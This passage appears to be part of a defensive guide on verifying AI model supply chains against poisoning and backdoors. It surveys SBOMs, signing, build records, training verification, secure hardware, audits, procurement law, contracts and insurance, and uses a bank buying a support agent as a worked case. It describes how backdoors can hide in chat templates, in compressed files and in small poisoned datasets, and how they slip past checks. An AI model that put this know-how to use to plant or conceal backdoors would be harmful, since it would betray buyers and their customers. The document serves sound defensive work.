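The provenance line matters most to a buyer worried about poisoning, but the buyer has to take it largely on trust. The G7 list mentions the tokenizer but has no element for the chat template, where an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the weights. The buyer should ask for a hash of every file in the package.

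### Looking up known flaws

An ordinary SBOM is useful mainly because other people publish lists of flawed components. When a new flaw is reported, an organisation can search its SBOMs and know within minutes which of its products contain the component. According to CISA, the recipient of an SBOM should also be able to conclude that a product is unaffected if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. This works for the software around a model. For example, a vendor that lists its training tools can quickly tell whether it used PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 or 2.6.3, the versions that attackers compromised in April.

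No comparable catalogue covers backdoors in weights, and there are no publicly confirmed commercial cases to list in one. Even if a catalogue existed, failing to find a model's hash in it would be almost no evidence that the model is safe. An attacker can change the hash completely by slightly altering a single weight, and every fine-tune of a sabotaged base model has its own hash.

Lineage would be more useful if somebody found a backdoor in a popular base model. Every organisation with accurate records could identify, that same day, the products built on the model. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists faster response to vulnerabilities and breaches as a benefit, and this is probably the main benefit for backdoors. An SBOM for AI helps with a recall, but it is weak evidence that a product is clean on the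 day of purchase. The G7 group writes that such an SBOM "by itself is not sufficient" to increase security along the supply chain.

### How complete are real records?

Records for public models leave out much of what a buyer would want. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, to generate a software bill of materials for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool also scores each record out of 100 by how many of the expected fields are filled in. The average score was 54, and the highest was 69.

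Even that average overstates how informative the records are. Every record had all the required fields, but a tool can fill in some of these, such as the serial number and format version, without any information about the model. The model-card fields, which cover training data, limitations and safety, were on average 20 percent complete. Only 39 percent of the records named any dataset.

The tool drew on public web pages, so the study measured what publishers choose to disclose. A vendor writing its own SBOM knows much more and could score much higher. But filling in a field raises the score even if the content is false. CISA's guidance does not cover checking an SBOM for accuracy or completeness, though it suggests using analysis tools to find software components that the SBOM omits. But no tool can recover a full list of training data from a model's weights.

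Some systems try to make the record harder to falsify afterwards by producing it during training. Erfan and colleagues cite AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, software environment and hashes as the model trains and then signs the result. The buyer still has to trust whoever runs the tool.

### What a signature covers

To sign a model, the vendor puts the hash $h_i = H(f_i)$ of each file $f_i$ in a list $m$ and signs the list:

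$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{secret key}}(m).$$

The buyer hashes the files it received, compares the results with $m$, and uses the vendor's public key to check that $\sigma$ is a valid signature for $m$. With SHA-256, a common hash function, an attacker would need around $2^{256}$ attempts to find a different file that matches a given hash. An attacker therefore has practically no way to swap a signed file without detection if somebody checks the signature.

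The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has written a specification that applies this method to models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains that the signature covers a list of hashes for all the files in a model's directory, which can include a tokenizer or a chat template as well as the weights. The specification builds on Sigstore, a framework for signing software. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. An honest vendor can check the log for signatures it didn't make.

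NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. Model size adds to the work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models take up more than a terabyte, and that every fine-tuned or compressed version needs new hashes and a new signature.

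*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21 percent. The count predates the OpenSSF specification, so it is a poor guide to today's share. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own "verified" label. That label offers little protection if an intruder is inside the site, as happened in July 2026. Buyers should get a vendor's public key from somewhere other than the site that hosts the files.

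A valid signature shows only that whoever controlled the key approved exactly these files. Somebody may have sabotaged the files before they were signed, as happened in the SolarWinds attack.

### Records of how a file was built

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the evidence of how a file was made. At build level 1, the producer supplies a record of the build process. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so the producer can't simply invent its contents. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from others and prevents the build's own steps from accessing the signing key.

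For a model, the build is the training run. A level 3 record could show which script ran, on which service, and the hash of the file it produced. An insider who edited the weights on a laptop afterwards would have no valid record for the edited version. But an insider who could change the training script would get a valid record for a sabotaged run, much as the Miasma worm's packages did at Red Hat. Level 3 also doesn't show whether the listed inputs were any good.

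### The file people actually run

Many people run compressed versions of open models. These often come from volunteers, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest volunteer can validly sign a compressed file with a backdoor in it. To show that the file is faithful to the original, somebody has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

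Developers of ordinary software have made good progress on making builds reproducible. The Debian project, which maintains a widely used version of Linux, can rebuild more than 96 percent of its packages byte for byte. Liu and Tsai looked for the information needed to do the same for 198 of the most-downloaded compressed-model repositories on Hugging Face. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them, but none recorded the full software environment, such as the compiler settings.

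In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any file in the most common compressed format from the published information alone. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Vendors could fix the problem with one compiler setting, which gave identical results on every platform tested and barely affected the model's quality.

Without an exact match, a checker has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide tampering among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that random tampering with up to about 0.2 percent of the weights would look like ordinary variation between computers. A targeted edit evaded their statistical check.

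Even an exact match doesn't protect the buyer from whoever made the original weights. Liu and Tsai cite an earlier attack in which the maker prepares full-precision weights so that compressing them, even without tampering, brings out the harmful behaviour. Repeating the compression would reproduce the harmful file, so buyers should run their tests and scans on the compressed version they plan to use.

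### Retraining a few segments

The records described so far can't show that particular data and code produced particular weights. A vendor could declare a clean dataset and train on a different one. Repeating the training to check would take as much compute as the original run, and even with the same data and code, it usually gives slightly different weights.

In Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, the vendor gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints saved during training. The verifier picks a checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains it on the data that the vendor says came next, and compares the result $\hat W_i$ with the vendor's next checkpoint $W_i$. The verifier accepts the segment if the difference is small compared with the distance that training moved the weights:

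$$\frac{\|\hat W_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat W_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)} < \epsilon.$$

For example, if training moved the weights by 10 units in both runs and the two results were 0.2 units apart, the ratio would be 2 percent. The verifier sets the tolerance $\epsilon$ by measuring how much honest reruns differ.

Retraining is expensive, so the verifier does it for only a few segments and uses a cheaper test on the rest. Models remember text best just after training on it. For a record $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the test measures

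$$\mathcal M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unused text} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. This number should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing $d$. If it doesn't, the vendor may have invented the checkpoint or left out the data.

A dishonest vendor might also try to construct an innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same weights. To prevent this, the protocol derives the random seed for training from a hash of the whole dataset:

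$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big),$$

where $\circ$ joins the pieces together and $r$ is a short random number that the vendor picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one record changes the entire order, so the vendor can't adjust the data afterwards to fit the finished model. The rule also leaves little room for a saboteur who works by choosing the random numbers, as in the strongest attack by Goldwasser and colleagues.

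Testing 1 percent of the data this way adds about 1.3 percent to the compute used for the original training, not counting the segments that the verifier retrains. The experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million weights and public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion weights. The tests detected spliced training runs and made-up checkpoints, and retraining detected a segment with 5 percent extra data from another source.

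A backdoor can need much less extra data than that. Each segment of the GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 420,000 tokens, would make up less than 0.1 percent of one segment. They might not shift the weights enough to exceed the tolerance, and a verifier who retrains three of the 18 segments at random has a 1 in 6 chance of picking the poisoned one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, because the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

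### Replaying every step

A verifier needs an exact match to catch small changes. But computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives $0.6000000000000001$, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives $0.6$. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and training repeats such sums a huge number of times. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that an auditor who reruns an honestly reported computation on other hardware may therefore fail to match the original result.

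*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the trainer records its rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different chip can copy them. This gave identical results for GPT-2 on three types of chip. If the trainer and auditor disagree, they compare hashes of the weights from halfway through training, then keep halving the section in which the disagreement began until they find the exact step, which a judge can then check. This takes about 15 comparisons for a run of 18,000 steps.

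*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights, released in September 2026. Anyone can replay every step of its pretraining bit for bit. The developer, Gensyn, forced all its chips to add numbers in the same order and published the data, the code and a checkpoint from every hundredth step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes.

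Exactness made training about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software. The run took 28 days on 48 high-end chips. To limit computing time, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it does worse than that model on standard benchmarks.

Replaying the whole run on one computer isn't feasible, so Gensyn proposes that many auditors each check some of the steps. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, judging by its reported speed and batch size. If a saboteur altered one step and the auditors replayed 1,000 at random, they would have about a 1.2 percent chance of finding it. To have a 95 percent chance, they would have to replay 95 percent of the steps.

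The auditors must also trust the software they use for the replay. Donaghy and colleagues describe Gensyn's library of exact operations as proprietary, so outsiders may not be able to inspect all of it. A sabotaged library could in principle give the same wrong answer in training and in the audit, much like Thompson's compiler.

### Proofs that hide the data

Replay requires the vendor to hand over its data and weights, which few commercial vendors will do. A zero-knowledge proof would let the vendor keep them secret. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights and data without revealing them. It then writes the training computation as a very large set of equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The buyer can check the proof quickly.

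Much of the work is proving that large sums are correct, since matrix multiplication is mostly sums. A method called sumcheck checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the vendor must give an answer consistent with its earlier ones. A vendor that cheated anywhere in the sum would almost certainly fail.

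Generating a proof of training is very slow for the vendor. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists published proving times. The largest fine-tuning proofs it lists are for models with 3 to 13 billion weights and use *VeriLoRA* (2025), which covers a common type of adapter training. Each training step takes two to four minutes to prove on one high-end chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

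At the reported speeds, proving a short fine-tune of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours, which a customer might accept for a model that handles sensitive work. But the proof doesn't check the base model, so it wouldn't reveal a backdoor already there.

Proving a full pretraining run is not feasible. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an old and fairly small image classifier. They consider this approach impractical for large language models. Their method instead has the vendor commit to its finished weights. The auditor then chooses some test text, and the vendor proves how well those weights predict it. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

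The vendor proves a test result, although the name stands for a proof of training. The proof guarantees that the vendor didn't swap the model or prepare it for the auditor's questions, but it doesn't show how the vendor trained the model. Like any test, it will probably miss a backdoor if the auditor's text lacks the trigger.

Proofs of this kind could be more useful to customers of hosted models. A vendor could commit to the weights that an outside evaluator examined, then prove that the same weights produced each answer. Xia and colleagues report that one older system took almost 15 minutes to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model, which would be fast enough for many uses.

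### Trusting a chip

Secure hardware is a much faster way to show what a computer ran. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA's AI chips to protect the weights and data wherever they are in the machine.

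If the program is a training script that also hashes the data it reads and the weights it writes, the signed result links the script, the data and the weights. *PAL\*M* (2026) develops this for large generative models and their datasets. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a tool that certifies each training step and sends the certificate straight to the verifier.

Secure hardware slows the running of a finished model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. It says organisations can also use this hardware for training but gives no figure for that slowdown, which could be higher because training moves more data between chips. Older equipment is a bigger obstacle. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that the most widely available secure hardware protects only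 the central processor, which is too slow to train a large model by itself.

In exchange for speed, the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. Physical security is hard to trust when the vendor is the suspect, because the machine may be in the vendor's own building. *PAL\*M* cites an attack called TEE.fail, which breaks the protection by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. Running the training in an independent company's data centre would make such an attack harder for the vendor.

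### A perfect proof of poisoned training

Suppose that all these problems disappeared and a vendor could prove beyond doubt that

$$W = \text{Train}(W_0, D, c, s),$$

where $W_0$ is the starting weights, $D$ the data, $c$ the code and $s$ the random seed. The proof would rule out undisclosed data and any later edit of the weights. It would hold equally well if $D$ contained 250 poisoned web pages, because honest training on poisoned data produces a backdoored model. The same goes for a backdoor in $W_0$ or a malicious instruction in $c$.

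Somebody still has to check the data, and a reviewer who samples it is no more likely to find the poison than before.

The proof does make that check more useful, because whatever the reviewer learns about $D$ then applies to the model the buyer receives. Without the proof, a dishonest vendor could show the reviewer a clean dataset and train on another. The proof also lets the buyer find out for certain whether the model was trained on a source that researchers later discover was poisoned.

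A vendor could also include a filter in the code, so that the proof would show that every record had passed it. The guarantee would be only as good as the filter, and filters are not very good against the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues tested.

| Record | Whom the buyer must trust | Outside poisoner | Insider | File swapper | Dishonest vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM for AI | Its author | Helps trace known poison | Little help | Stops, if the buyer checks signed hashes | No help |
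| Signature | Whoever controls the key | No help | No help if the insider can get a file signed | Stops | No help |
| SLSA level 3 record | The build service | Little help | Stops edits made outside the build | Stops | Little help if the vendor runs the service |
| Partial retraining | The verifier | No help | Catches large changes | Stops, with a hash | Catches large changes |
| Full replay | The auditors and their software | Lets others inspect the exact data | Stops undeclared changes | Stops | Stops undeclared changes |
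| Zero-knowledge training proof | The cryptography and the proof software | No help with hidden data | Stops undeclared changes | Stops | Stops undeclared changes |
| Attested training | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | No help by itself | Stops most undeclared changes | Stops | Stops most, barring physical attacks |

The outside poisoner is the hardest of the four to stop with records, since everything the vendor declares may be true. Full replay helps most because it requires open data, which anyone can search for poison. Most commercial vendors will instead want a proof that keeps the data secret, which prevents the buyer from searching it. The vendor would then have to let an independent reviewer examine the data and sign the data's hash, so that the buyer could check that it matches the hash in the proof.

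## What can contracts, certificates and audits add?

An independent reviewer can examine a vendor's training data only if the vendor agrees, and the buyer usually gets that agreement through a contract. Contracts can also require the vendor to report incidents, delay updates until the buyer has tested them, and pay if something goes wrong. Many vendors offer certificates instead, which cost the buyer nothing and require the vendor to grant much less access.

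### What the auditor looked at

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's internal controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

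Auditors do much of that checking by sample. To test a rule that a second person must approve every change to the software, an auditor might pick 25 changes and ask to see the approvals. If an insider made one unapproved change among 2,000, the sample would have about a 1 percent chance of including it. The vendor also decides which systems the report covers, so a report on its website and customer database may leave out the computers that train its models.

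ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its annex lists 93 controls, and a company seeking certification records which ones it applies, and why, in a statement of applicability. A certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is more relevant to the buyer because it covers how a company manages AI. Its 38 controls include recording where data came from, checking data quality, testing AI systems and overseeing suppliers, and its guidance lists data poisoning as a threat to consider. The auditor checks that the company has a process for these things and follows it.

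None of the three requires the auditor to test a model for backdoors or search its training data for poison, so a vendor could honestly earn all of them and still sell a sabotaged model. They are most useful against an insider, so a buyer should ask for the full SOC 2 report and the statement of applicability, and check whether both cover the training systems. The buyer can also pay an accountant to do specific checks, such as hashing the training data on the vendor's premises and comparing the result with the hash in the bill of materials.

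### What the US government asks of vendors

The main federal rules on buying AI focus more on performance, government data and political neutrality than on sabotage. The first is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies. AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) reproduces its main text. Contracts must let agencies regularly evaluate a system on data that the vendor can't see, and vendors must provide "the access and time necessary" for this. OMB also encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly. The main text sets no requirements on poisoned data or backdoors, but hidden test data makes it harder for a vendor to prepare a model for the test.

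In December 2025 OMB added a second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires every new order for a large language model to include contract terms on what the Trump administration calls "unbiased AI principles". Agencies must ask for documents such as a model card, which briefly describes a model and its limits. For a supply chain, the questions that matter are about pretraining, post-training and modifications by third parties, and these are optional, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting.

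Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that OMB told agencies not to require vendors to disclose weights. An agency that follows this advice for a hosted model can't run a weight scan itself. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) describes contract templates that the Defense Department issued in October for the same principles. They came with a warning that suppliers further from the original developer generally have less information to give, so a reseller may know little about the model.

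The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, put a clause for large language models into effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may suspend a model at any time and may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The "other factors" wording is broad enough to cover a search for backdoor triggers. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful.

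*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors must vet their subcontractors and report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. Contractors can show compliance partly through signed statements from those subcontractors, so some of the evidence is only the subcontractors' own claims.

The clause also distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose code and training data are public as well. It exempts contractors from passing its foreign-control terms down to suppliers of fully open models, but not to suppliers of open-weight models. That distinction makes sense for poisoning too, since outsiders can search training data for poisoned examples only if the data is public.

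Of the US rules described here, only defence law names data poisoning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI the department buys. The framework must cover insider threats, supply-chain risks "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", and "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems". The law extends to weights, training data and evaluation software. Its companion, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025), orders a department-wide policy on threats that include model tampering and "model serialization attacks", meaning malicious code in model files.

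Neither section specifies which tests contractors should run. The duties will apply to contractors only once the department changes its acquisition rules, and Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress report but not for the rules. In *CMMC for AI?*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the requirements to influence the wider market because the department buys so much.

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget withdrew its rule that software suppliers must attest to their security practices, leaving each agency to judge the risk. Bills of materials for AI remain voluntary, but makers of internet-connected medical devices must give US regulators an ordinary software bill of materials before they can sell a device.

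### European and British rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take, where appropriate, "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on training data and on pre-trained components. The Act calls these attacks data poisoning and model poisoning. Article 10 also requires providers to manage how they collect data and where it comes from.

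Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a term that fits an outsider who poisons data or swaps files much better than a vendor who sabotages its own product. It also covers only high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

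The Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must draw up a software bill of materials covering at least a product's top-level dependencies. They must show it to the authorities on request but need not give it to customers. They must also take care that third-party components, including free ones, don't compromise the product's security. A service that runs entirely on the vendor's computers generally falls outside the Act, so customers of hosted models can't rely on it.

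Public buyers in the EU can use model contract clauses that a group of procurement specialists updated in 2025 with support from the European Commission. The full version is for high-risk systems, and a lighter one is for others. The full version turns the AI Act's duties, including those on data poisoning, into contractual promises to the buyer, and gives the buyer a right to audit. A public body can therefore impose these duties by contract now, although the law will not require them until the end of 2027. The clauses leave liability to the rest of the contract, so copying them unchanged does not settle who pays for the damage from a backdoor.

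Under the UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should record where and when they got public training data, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. They should also publish hashes of the model components they release and test the security of each major update as if it were a new model. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model should record its reasons, and anyone adopting a released model should rerun its evaluations. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223, which buyers can cite in a contract.

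| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who examines the model |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's 2025 purchasing memorandum | Agencies, and vendors through their contracts | The agency, usually through queries |
| GSA clause | Vendors whose contracts include it | The agency, if it chooses to |
| Section 1513 | Defence contractors, once the acquisition rules change | Not yet settled |
| EU model clauses | Suppliers whose contracts include them | The buyer or its auditor |
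| UK code and EN 304 223 | Anyone who agrees to it by contract | The developer, then the organisation adopting the model |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Usually the maker itself |

None of these instruments specifies a backdoor scan or a detection rate that a scan must reach. A buyer who wants either has to write it into the contract.

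### A bank buys a support agent

Suppose a bank in the EU wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions, freeze lost cards and refund small charges. A vendor offers one for €500,000 a year. The vendor fine-tuned an open-weight model on 60,000 support conversations and will deliver the model files for the bank to run itself.

The agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. It would become high-risk if the bank later used it to decide who gets a loan, and the bank could then take on the provider's duties. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), already applies to the bank's technology suppliers. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator full rights to inspect the vendor. The bank can't lawfully give that work to a vendor that refuses, so banks have more bargaining power than most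 buyers.

Before signing, the bank should ask for the following.

| Evidence | What the bank does with it |
|---|---|
| All the model's files, the name of its base model and the base developer's published hashes | Confirms the base is genuine, compares the two models and scans both |
| The fine-tuning data and training settings | Searches every record and trains clean versions for comparison |
| A written description of what fine-tuning should change | Identifies unexpected changes, and has a standard for a later claim |
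| A bill of materials with the G7's elements for AI | Finds out quickly whether a later warning affects the agent |
| A SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers the training systems | Checks the vendor's controls on its own staff |
| Results of the vendor's backdoor scans, with error rates on models that somebody else sabotaged | Decides how much a pass is worth |

If the vendor won't release its training data, the contract should provide for an independent evaluator, bound by a confidentiality agreement, and give the bank the right to see the full findings.

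The audit clause should cover the fine-tuning company, if the vendor used one, and should let the bank's auditor repeat part of the training. The bank usually can't get rights against the base model's developer, because the vendor downloaded the model under a public licence. The bank therefore has to rely on its own scan of the base model, or pick a vendor that built on a better documented one.

The bank should require the vendor to report any *suspicion* of tampering within 24 hours. GSA's 72-hour deadline would leave a possibly sabotaged agent handling accounts for three days. The duty should cover stolen signing keys, malicious packages on the training machines and any warning about the base model or a data source. The vendor should also keep the training data, logs and every delivered checkpoint for several years, since investigators may need them long after delivery.

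Updates need as much care as the first delivery. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), GSA's June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and to provide side-by-side access to the old and new models for a minimum evaluation period. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy this combination of notice, early access and their own tests. The bank's contract should also require that no new weights go live until the bank has recorded their hash and approved them, and that the bank can return to the previous version at once. Urgent security fixes to the surrounding software can follow a faster route if they don't change the weights.

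The contract also has to set out who pays for losses. Standard terms often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses, while open-model licences usually disclaim all warranties. Unless the bank negotiates different terms, it would bear most of a large loss.

| Where the backdoor came from | Likely result under standard terms | Fairer term for the bank to seek |
|---|---|---|
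| The base model | The bank pays, beyond any claim within the vendor's cap | The vendor pays up to a much higher cap, because it chose the base |
| The vendor's data, staff or systems | The vendor pays up to its cap, if the bank proves a breach | The vendor pays up to the higher cap without proof of fault |
| Files swapped during delivery | The parties dispute who was responsible | The vendor pays unless the bank failed to check the signed hashes |
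| The bank's own later fine-tuning | The bank pays | The bank pays |

The bank can often work out which row applies once it knows the trigger. It tests the trigger on the original base model, then on the file the vendor delivered, then on the agent in use. The first one that produces the payload shows roughly where the backdoor entered. A weak backdoor in the base model might appear only after fine-tuning strengthens it, so the contract should treat the result as a presumption that either side can rebut.

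The bank remains responsible to its regulator whatever the contract provides, and it must usually refund customers for payments they did not authorise. The contract only determines how much of that money the bank can recover.

### Can anyone enforce a warranty against backdoors?

A warranty that a model has no backdoors is hard to enforce if it doesn't define "backdoor", because the bank would have to prove that there was one. If tests and scans can't reliably find backdoors, a court may not do any better. Enforcement is even harder if the bank must also prove that somebody planted the backdoor on purpose.

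Much of the difficulty disappears if the warranty covers the agent's behaviour. The vendor could promise, regardless of who is responsible, that no phrase, date or other cue will make the agent take a listed action, such as sending account data to an outside address. If an investigator finds a trigger that produces this action in 28 of 30 trials, against none in 30 without it, the breach is easy to demonstrate. Finding the trigger is still hard, though logs of what the agent read just before it misbehaved would narrow the search. Subtle payloads remain a problem because an agent that steers a few customers towards a worse product might simply be performing badly.

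The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, addresses a similar problem for consumers. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if the maker withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it wouldn't cover the bank's own losses. But the bank could include the same presumption in its contract for cases where the vendor has failed to keep the agreed logs or checkpoints.

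Supporters of liability have a broader reply, which is that a warranty can be useful even if few claims succeed, because the prospect of paying makes vendors spend more on prevention. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the chance of a backdoor by $\Delta$. Let $L$ be the customer's loss, $C$ the liability cap and $q$ the chance that the customer discovers the backdoor and wins its claim. For a vendor that cares only about this liability, the precaution pays if

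$$c < \Delta \, q \, \min(L, C).$$

In an invented example, checking the fine-tuning data costs the vendor €30,000 and cuts the chance of a backdoor from 1 to 0.5 percent. A backdoor would cost the bank €20 million, so the check prevents €100,000 of expected loss and is well worth doing. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at €500,000 and the bank has a 20 percent chance of winning a claim, the check saves the vendor only $0.005 \times 0.2 \times 500{,}000 = €500$, so the vendor would skip it.

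Raising the cap to €10 million and the chance of winning to 70 percent increases the vendor's saving to €35,000, just enough to pay for the check. A penalty of only €50,000 for skipping the check has the same effect if an audit has a 70 percent chance of discovering the omission, since it also costs the vendor €35,000 on average. The buyer can enforce this penalty without anyone finding a backdoor, so promises about specific precautions are probably worth more to a buyer than a general promise about the finished model.

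A vendor with 100 similar customers would save €50,000 even under the low cap, so it would do the check. But one backdoor could bring 100 claims at once, and a small vendor might go bankrupt before paying them.

There is no direct evidence on whether liability changes AI vendors' precautions, because there are no publicly confirmed commercial backdoors to sue over. Cases involving ordinary software give the sceptics some support. SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million over its compromised updates, but the money went to shareholders who had sued over the fall in its share price, not to customers. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped millions of computers in 2024, Delta Air Lines claimed losses of about $500 million, while CrowdStrike maintained that its contract capped any liability at single-digit millions. A Georgia judge let much of Delta's case go ahead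 in 2025, including a claim of gross negligence, so a cap doesn't always block a larger claim at the outset.

The history of GSA's clause suggests that vendors take liability seriously. Will reports that, after criticism from industry, the agency capped a contractor's payment towards decommissioning a system after termination for cause at 25 percent of the affected order. The agency also now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual. Companies would be unlikely to argue over terms they expected never to matter, but their objections don't show that tougher terms would have produced safer models.

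Liability can also make suppliers leave a market. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied US companies that supplied plastics for medical implants and faced a surge in lawsuits around 1990. Large suppliers withdrew, and innovation in implants fell sharply compared with innovation in other medical devices. An open-weight developer that became liable for every product built on its model might stop releasing weights, which would leave buyers with less to inspect. Holding the vendor that chose and sold the model liable instead avoids much of that risk.

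### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make a small vendor's promise worth something, and insurers may insist on precautions before they sell a policy. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, where users need a second proof of identity to log in. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had misdescribed its use of this protection, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

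The same could happen with AI. Morgan Lewis expects that insurers may include AI bills of materials in their questionnaires. But insurers learned from thousands of claims which precautions worked against ransomware. They have no comparable record for backdoors, so for now they have little basis for charging a lower premium to a vendor that scans its models.

Insurance policies differ in how they treat AI risks. In 2024 AXA XL began offering an extension to its cyber policies that covers data poisoning, among other risks, for companies that build their own generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can refuse claims that a cyber policy might have paid, so some combinations of policies could leave a customer with no cover.

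Lloyd's of London has also required its insurers since 2023 to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A foreign intelligence service is one of the likelier sources of a long-planned, targeted backdoor, so the exclusion could apply where losses are largest. The bank should therefore read both its own policy and the vendor's, ask both insurers in writing whether they cover a poisoned model from a third party, and set the vendor's liability cap no higher than the vendor and its insurer could pay.

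## When is the vendor itself the risk?

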